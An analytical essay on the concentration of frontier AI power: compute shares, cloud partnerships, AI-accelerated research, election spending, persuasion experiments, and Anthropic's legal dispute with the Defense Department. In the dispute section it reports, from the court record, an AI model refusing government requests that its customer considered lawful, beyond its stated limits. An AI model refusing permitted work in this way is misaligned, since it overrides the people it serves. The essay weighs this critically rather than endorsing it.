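# Concentrating AI power in a few developers: the arguments for and against, and what building consensus would require of them

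## What a few developers control, and why they are few

A few companies build the most capable AI systems, and they use a large share of the computing power that such work needs. The five with the most computing power at the end of 2025 were probably OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, founded by Elon Musk). Economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers disagree about the consequences. Some fear that whoever controls very capable AI would come to control governments and citizens. Others think a few careful developers are safer than many hurried ones, or that a company well ahead of its rivals has time to spend on safety. Much of the disagreement depends on facts that are easy to confuse: what these companies own and what they rent, how far ahead any of them is, and why there are so few of them.

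### Models, compute and weights

The AI models at issue here are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer or a working computer program. Developers train a model by feeding it enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The frontier moves quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead in 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, as Korinek and Vipra found in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), a study of the industry's market structure.

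Compute means the chips and processing used to train and run AI models. A common unit, the H100-equivalent, comes from *AI Chip Owners*, a data set by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. It is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a million chips that each do 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 count as 2.3 million units. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its data centres then had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

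OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of that hardware. They rent it from cloud providers, companies that run data centres and sell time on them. The biggest data-centre companies, called "hyperscalers", are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta also develop frontier models, but they spend a great deal of compute on search, advertising and recommendations, and Google rents much of its own to outside customers. So the companies that own the chips are only partly the same as those that train frontier models with them.

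The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else uses the model on the developer's terms, including its prices and its right to refuse a customer. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, because the developer publishes the weights. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta published the weights because it makes its money from advertising and lost nothing by giving a model away, and because it started late. The first Llama was clearly below the frontier, they argue, and a free model was the only way for Meta to matter in the market.

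### Market share, capability lead and political power

People use "concentration" to mean at least three things. Market concentration is how much of a market's sales or capacity a few firms hold. A capability lead is how far one developer's best model is ahead of the next's, often expressed in months of progress. Political power is the ability to decide, or strongly shape, what governments and citizens can do.

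Political power is the hardest of these to measure. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues draw on the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Later theorists added the ability to keep a question off the agenda and the ability to shape what people want. Kim and colleagues list reducing power to resources, such as money, among the common mistakes in measuring it. The same applies to chips. A company with a million chips might turn them into power over someone through lobbying, election spending or other routes, but the number of chips doesn't show whether it has.

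Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, shows how much the three can differ. Korinek and Vipra report that in February 2024 analysts at Wells Fargo put its share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98 percent. Nvidia also offered its own AI models, but it was not among the four top-ranked developers they listed that November. Its market share also did not let it choose its customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Nvidia's official exports of the H20, a chip it sold to China, paused when tighter US export controls covered it, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in the country. By April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to ship the more advanced H200 to China, so it may have more influence over whom it sells to than the H20 episode suggests.

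A developer can also have a top-ranked model without a large share of the market. Anthropic briefly held first place on a leading public ranking of models in March 2024. In a breakdown of generative AI spending for the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft together had 69 percent, and Anthropic was not listed separately.

The distinction matters because people arguing about AI power tend to switch from one sense of the word to another. Korinek and Vipra do connect the senses, writing that if AI can do any cognitive task a human can, market concentration would probably become an unprecedented accumulation of power. Their claim is about future systems, and someone who accepts it still needs to explain how the power would be exercised.

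### Measuring market concentration

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 100 × 100 = 10,000. Five equal firms score 5 × 20 × 20 = 2,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40 percent adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10 percent each add 400 in total.

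Epoch AI has published median estimates of the compute that each of the five large developers used in December 2025. The figures below are calculated as if those five were the whole market.

| Developer | Compute (thousand H100-equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 19.4% | 377 |
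| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127 | 100% | about 2,220 |

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Here that number is about four and a half, so the five firms are not wildly unequal. The inputs are rough, though. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million, and using the top of that range, with the others unchanged, raises the index to about 2,450.

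A bigger problem is the choice of market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers probably had less than half. Measured against that worldwide total, OpenAI's share falls to 11 percent, and the five together contribute only about 325 points to the index, before counting other users. If the index counts owners instead of users, Google alone contributes 625 points, because it owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. An index for "AI" therefore means little unless its market is specified. The five-developer figure is probably the most relevant to who can train the next frontier model, though it overstates concentration somewhat because it leaves out all Chinese developers and all smaller ones.

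### Costs, chips and partners

In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which was happening "almost overnight, almost by accident". Gupta, who reported the interview for the Indian news site Mint, also quotes him on "a certain randomness" in how a few people end up leading companies that grow so fast. The small number of developers owes more to ordinary costs than to chance, though chance may well explain why it is these people and these companies.

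A developer must pay to train a model before earning anything from it, and that cost is the same whether ten people use the model or a billion. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, when spending on frontier training had been tripling every year. An entrant must also pay for experiments, including the ones that fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent. Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, and Epoch AI thinks roughly half of the company's compute that year went to research and training, which would be about $8 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute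 in 2026.

High fixed costs create economies of scale, which favour large developers. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a developer spends $8 billion a year on research and training, and that each answer costs one cent to produce. If it sells a trillion answers a year, the fixed cost adds 0.8 cents to each, for a total of 1.8 cents. A rival that spends the same on research and training but sells a tenth as many answers has a total cost of 9 cents per answer. The rival can charge more, lose money, or do less research and fall behind. Large developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can check code, plan holidays and edit text, which spreads the cost of training over many industries.

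The number of developers that can survive then depends on how fast the cost of staying at the frontier grows relative to revenue. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and that staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. There is then room for at most six developers. If that cost triples while the market only doubles, there is room for at most four. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost increasingly pushes the market towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. They also say that nobody knows whether costs or revenues will grow faster. Revenue has grown quickly since they wrote. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Smaller companies struggled more. In March 2024 Microsoft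 hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that trained its own models, alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai respectively. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in those deals.

They compare this with the digital platforms of the 2000s, where years of loss-making competition left one or two survivors. The comparison holds for economies of scale and for users' reluctance to switch. It is weaker on network effects, since one person gains little from another's use of ChatGPT. User data helps improve a model but is not the main source of its quality. Large developers also have an advantage in hiring, because researchers want to work where the chips are, and an entrant usually has to pay a premium to hire them away from the leaders.

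Developers need chips as well as money, and a few firms own most of the world's AI computing power. The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers' capital spending will be $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027.

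OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI gives an example of what would happen if that continued. The two companies start with a combined 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share then grows by a third every year, doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. It can't keep growing like this for much longer, because by then their growth depends on how fast the world can make chips. The example is not a forecast, but it shows how a modest difference in growth rates could make the use of compute, which is fairly dispersed today, much more concentrated.

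Some AI developers own almost no chips but are among the largest users of them, mostly through deals with cloud providers. The fullest public account of those deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which shares responsibility for US competition law. The staff studied three partnerships, using the agency's power to demand documents. According to public reports, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

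In return the cloud companies received a good deal more than a claim on profits. The terms varied from deal to deal. FTC staff found:

- equity and rights to a share of revenue, with the possibility of a full takeover left open;
- rights of consultation and control, and in some cases exclusivity;
- commitments by the developer to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud (the staff call this "circular spending");
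- access to the developer's intellectual property, its finances and the performance of its models.

All three cloud companies also build their own AI models, so a developer in such a deal shows its technology and accounts to a competitor. Contractual and technical barriers make it hard to leave. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships can lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. The FTC staff, however, did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they limited their findings to these three deals, based on documents that run to September 2024.

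The partnerships may have reduced concentration, because without them OpenAI and Anthropic might never have reached the frontier, and the field would have been left to companies with their own data centres. But they also add to it by making two of the leading developers depend on companies that are also their rivals. That dependence has loosened since the staff studied the partnerships. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon as well. Anthropic, which already used Amazon and Google, has added CoreWeave.

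### When AI speeds up AI research

The forces described so far also exist in other industries with expensive factories. AI may have one that steel and aircraft lack, because an AI model can help design its successor. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. If a developer's in-house model is better than its rivals' models, its researchers make faster progress on the next one, and its lead may keep growing.

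If two developers start level and one progresses 20 percent faster because of its AI tools, after a year it will have made the progress that takes its rival 14.4 months, a lead of 2.4 months. If the advantage stays at 20 percent, the lead grows by 2.4 months a year, to 4.8 months after two years and 7.2 after three. The lead compounds only if the advantage grows with it. If the advantage doubled each year, from 20 percent to 40 and then 80, the lead would be 7.2 months after two years and 16.8 after three.

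So how strongly do better models speed up research? Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists writing in September 2026, try to answer this with a model of the loop. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent. Three of these matter in the basic version. Call *a* the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the discovery of further improvements, where efficiency means how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Call *b* the effect of efficiency on a model's capabilities, and *c* the effect of capabilities on the discovery of improvements. Progress in efficiency then accelerates by itself, with no additional staff or chips, when

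*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

If the sum is below one, growth slows unless someone keeps adding people or hardware. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth slows. If AI became more useful to researchers and *c* rose from 0.8 to 1.3, the sum would be 1.05, slightly above one.

To compare this with data, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) arrived. That is well below the threshold, but they say the figure has been rising lately.

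The estimate also lends some support to the 20 percent in the earlier example. At 9 percent a point, a developer whose in-house model is two points better than its rival's would be about 19 percent more productive at research (1.09 × 1.09 = 1.188). Its progress might speed up by less if its experiments have to wait for chips.

The threshold of one also matters for the gap between developers. If two developers have equal and constant staff and chips, and each builds only on its own discoveries, one that starts 2.4 months behind will retrace the leader's path and stay 2.4 months behind. The gap in efficiency shrinks below the threshold, where each month brings a smaller proportional gain than the last, and grows above it, where each month brings a larger one. Korinek and Vipra put this informally, writing that a leader can pull away as long as further progress doesn't get harder too fast. By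 Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, progress is still getting harder too fast for that to happen.

The loop may stall even if it crosses the line. Research could run short of human judgement, data, or chips for experiments and for running AI researchers. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. If two procedures each use half of the compute in training and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating that one's compute use would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that as developers put more compute and more AI agents on a problem, more of the work gets lost or repeated, so progress looks closer to a straight line than to an explosion.

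None of this is settled. Two of the nine economists work at METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In a note that METR (2026) published, they call their own calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Developers hold most of the data that would narrow the range, such as how much they spend on running AI models for their own research. In *When AI builds itself*, one of the few accounts from inside a developer, Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. It also says that a system able to design its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

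When a developer releases its best model promptly, rivals' engineers can often use it too, and the loop then speeds up everyone. The leader's private advantage comes from the gap between the model it uses in-house and the best one available to others. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest, as one remedy, giving outsiders swift access to the leading companies' most capable tools, though they caution that such access carries its own safety risks.

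### What pulls the other way

The top spot in the rankings changed hands several times in 2024, which suggests that no developer was pulling away. Korinek and Vipra record that, in a ranking based on users' choices between two answers, Anthropic briefly held first place in March and Google DeepMind displaced OpenAI in early August. OpenAI tended to release an update shortly after losing first place, and it was back on top by November. Such turnover is easy when margins are small, and in November the best model beat the runner-up only 55 percent of the time.

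Those changes are good evidence against a runaway leader in 2024, but they don't cover the two years since. They are weaker evidence against concentration, since a few companies could take turns leading for years without anyone else coming close. The ranking also covers only models that the public can use, and a developer's best internal model may be some way ahead of those.

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap is 8 points on the capabilities index, comparable to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A developer with the 20 percent advantage from the earlier example would need 20 months to build a four-month lead. Others with the hardware can therefore probably run a rough equivalent of whatever a closed developer charges for or withholds today before long. The small gap also suggests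 that chips are not the only factor, because DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, stays fairly close to the leaders even though Chinese companies own about a twentieth of the world's AI compute.

Prices have fallen as well. Korinek and Vipra record that OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in the twenty months after GPT-4 came out, and at the end of 2024 many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. Firms with market power usually charge more than that, although firms sometimes keep prices low in the hope of gaining market power later. Better algorithms also make it cheaper to enter the market. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, or to a tenth by one estimate, and training a model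 to the level of GPT-2 took about 700 times less in 2026 than when GPT-2 came out in 2019.

But those savings apply to a fixed level of capability. They make it cheap to match the best model of two years ago, while the cost of matching the current best keeps rising. The hourly rent for an AI chip also rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand for compute from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

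Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked third in the world. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the frontier was open to anyone willing to spend enough. By the end of 2025, xAI had more than 600,000 H100-equivalents but probably still had the least computing power of the five. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first large data centre and part of its second for up to $15 billion a year.

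## How AI companies gain influence through ordinary politics

Companies that control frontier AI could gain political power legally, without a coup. A few companies control the chips and models that officials, campaigns and voters increasingly rely on. They can use this technology, and the money it earns them, to influence public decisions. If nobody outside that small group can match or check this influence, the companies end up with far more say than other firms and citizens.

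The last step is the hardest to defend, because every large industry tries to influence politics, and most face opposition from rivals and regulators. Frontier developers could spend heavily on elections like anyone else. They might also supply software that a government can't easily replace and the most persuasive advocate for any cause, and they might know more about their own systems than the officials who regulate them.

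### Money

Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. In 2026, two networks of them fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

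Their biggest clash came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, the state assembly member who wrote New York's AI safety law, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million supporting him. These figures are CNBC's count from official filings, as reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35 percent to 39 percent.

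It's hard to say which side's spending achieved its aim. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, points out that Lasher had himself co-sponsored the safety bill that the industry opposed (*AI is power-hungry in that other way*, a 2026 Bloomberg column published in ThePrint). Mukunda thinks the industry gained anyway, because every American politician now knows it will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. He may be right, but this kind of fear is hard to observe, since its effect would mostly be that some bills are never introduced.

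Most public developments after June went against Leading the Future and its donors. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman backed out of giving the group a second $25 million because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the Bores campaign. In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws, won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's help. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

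Over the campaign, Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Both networks concentrated on primaries, which received about 74 percent of the $78.5 million that CNBC had counted in spending on federal candidates by 20 October. Leading the Future thought its money had more effect in primaries, where it could make a candidate's name familiar and shape their views on AI early, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites a different explanation from the Intercept, whose reporter found that the networks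 cut back sharply once they saw how the public felt about AI and data centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Other industries spend this way too, and some spend more. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million on the same elections, well above the two AI networks combined. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. He controls a frontier developer, but he also has rocket and satellite businesses, so that total probably shouldn't all be counted as AI money. Based on election spending alone, the AI companies look like a large new lobby, but not an unprecedented one.

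They also spent much of the money against each other, which limits their influence, but unevenly. A federal AI law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, while 41 senators can usually block one. Equal spending on both sides therefore favours the side that wants to block. The companies also don't oppose each other where their interests coincide. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry, so neither is likely to campaign for a smaller industry.

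Lobbying continues between elections and gets less attention. The biggest technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and had about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress, according to DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, an essay by the historian William Dalrymple. Much of that lobbying has nothing to do with AI. Dalrymple also reports that technology companies and executives gave $35 million to Donald Trump's inauguration fund, and he thinks they soon got an executive order curbing state AI laws in return. The timing fits, but the administration already disliked regulation and might have signed the order anyway.

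### Dependence, and Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

When a government department builds its work around a company's model, the company gains some control over what the department can do, because it can write limits into the contract and train the model to refuse certain requests. The department can stop using the model, but first it has to find a replacement and rebuild whatever relied on the old one, possibly during a war. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, went through most of this with Anthropic in 2026.

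The department began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets with no human involved.

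The talks broke down in the winter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

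Hegseth had relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the dispute went to two courts, which reached opposite results. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under that law in March and struck it down on 27 August, holding that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The other law is broader, applying to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

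The two judges in the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions. They held that the law depends on what a supplier does, regardless of its motives, and that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They also excused the department for skipping the advance notice the law requires, reasoning that notice would have made no difference. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant.

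On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies can still use Claude.

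In one reading of the dispute, a supplier's refusal acts as a check on the state. AI may make surveillance cheap that nobody could afford when it took thousands of analysts, and the laws on it may not have caught up. If the "lawful" standard permits too much, a supplier that refuses sets a limit that legislators haven't yet written. A group of former national security officials and Catholic theologians backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing.

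The same refusal can also be seen as a private veto, because nobody elected Anthropic's executives and the military can't remove them if Claude refuses a lawful task. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Those refusals seem to go beyond the two limits that Anthropic says it kept. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also described wider limits, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management software. The two sides therefore disagree about how much the company was refusing and whether it should be able to refuse.

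People who like Anthropic's two limits tend to prefer the first reading, but another developer could use the same mechanism to impose limits they dislike. For example, it could refuse to help defend an ally because it sells a lot of software to the attacker. So whether suppliers should have this kind of veto is a separate question from whether Anthropic used it well.

The veto was fairly weak, though it did cause delay. US forces used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. This suggests that the department couldn't immediately do without it. But the department could switch suppliers, because several other companies have models near the frontier. If one developer were two years ahead of the rest, switching would mean fighting with much worse tools, so that developer's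 refusal would matter far more. Dependence on a supplier therefore becomes more dangerous as the supplier's lead in capability grows.

The government did more than take its business elsewhere. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that a department can simply not buy a model it doesn't like, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The phrase comes from a party to the case, but the worry behind it is reasonable. If the state can punish any developer that sets limits, the power that comes with frontier AI may end up with whoever runs the state.

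A government can also come to depend on AI companies economically. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes companies asking the US government for money and regulatory help with chips, data centre permits and energy. It adds that seven technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares. A government has reason to avoid rules that might make the stock market fall, even if no one lobbies it. The seven include Apple and Tesla, though, so the figure overstates how much of the market depends on frontier AI.

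### Persuasion

AI may now be better at persuading people than lobbyists and campaigners, who do it for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, in which either an AI model or a human tried to win them over, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

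The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

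| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The first four leads in the table compare the humans with the average for AI across the studies. The AI that the debaters faced before coaching did somewhat better than that average and beat them by 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap more than the table shows. No individual persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

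The AI seems to win by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

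In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also vanished. A campaign that used AI to persuade someone in January would have little effect left by November, so it would have to keep talking to them. Outside a paid study, most people won't spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's AI.

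Hundreds of millions of people already talk to a chatbot every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that supply the AI may gain more power than the campaigns that use it. If two candidates have the same model, its persuasive power cancels out. The developer could still tilt the contest by training the model to argue one side better, or to decline to argue the other. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility, but their experiments measured models' ability to persuade, not whether any developer has used it this way.

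They also describe how cheap persuasion could spread power more widely, for example by helping a small charity compete with a rich one. That seems plausible while good models are widely available. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and the AI in these experiments needed no special training to win.

### Expertise

A legislator who wants to write a safety rule for AI needs to know what the best models can do, and the developers usually know first. They test models before release and decide which results to publish. Economists who tried to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research ran into this problem. The appeals court in Washington relied partly on Anthropic's own description of how it builds restrictions into Claude. Without lying, a company in this position can influence which questions officials ask by choosing what to tell them.

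Governments then have a practical reason to include developers in their discussions. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the 2026 summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, where by Mukunda's account the leaders treated them as peers. Mukunda objects that power is zero-sum, so treating company executives as equals leaves less of it for the people who represent everyone else. But the executives were invited, and giving advice did not give them a vote. How much influence they gained depends on whether the leaders could get advice from anyone else.

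Governments can sometimes get information about AI developers without relying on what the developers choose to share. The Federal Trade Commission's staff used a legal demand to obtain the contracts between cloud providers and developers. Five of the eight people who wrote the persuasion study work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. But they tested publicly available models, and to learn about unreleased ones, a government generally needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

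In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated power centralisation among the five most severe risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. It was also one of only five risks to which they gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results even with practical countermeasures. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

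The panel may have overestimated these probabilities, since it gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. They also asked about power centralisation as a single risk, so the ratings don't show how many experts had lobbying in mind and how many were thinking of something closer to a coup. The panel did agree that developers and governments have the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks, and it judged users and the public the most exposed to them.

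### The comparison with the East India Company

Mukunda compares AI companies with the British East India Company, which began as a trading firm in 1600 and ended up governing much of India. It issued its own coins, taxed the population, judged court cases and had roughly 260,000 soldiers, twice as many as Britain. It raised taxes in Bengal during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed at least a million people. Almost one in four members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned its shares or were on its payroll. Dalrymple, who has written four books about the company, estimates that around 40 percent of members held its stock and that its army had about 200,000 soldiers in 1803.

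The comparison with the East India Company is weakest on coercion, its most vivid part. The company could force peasants in Bengal to pay taxes because it had soldiers. No AI company can tax anyone or run a court, and its customers can cancel. The British state had also granted the East India Company a monopoly on trade east of the Cape of Good Hope and authority to wage war. AI developers have no such charter, and they compete with each other. Mukunda admits that nobody has monopolised AI yet, but argues that the companies' valuations make sense only if one of them eventually does. However, investors can be wrong, and several firms could each earn a great deal in a large enough market.

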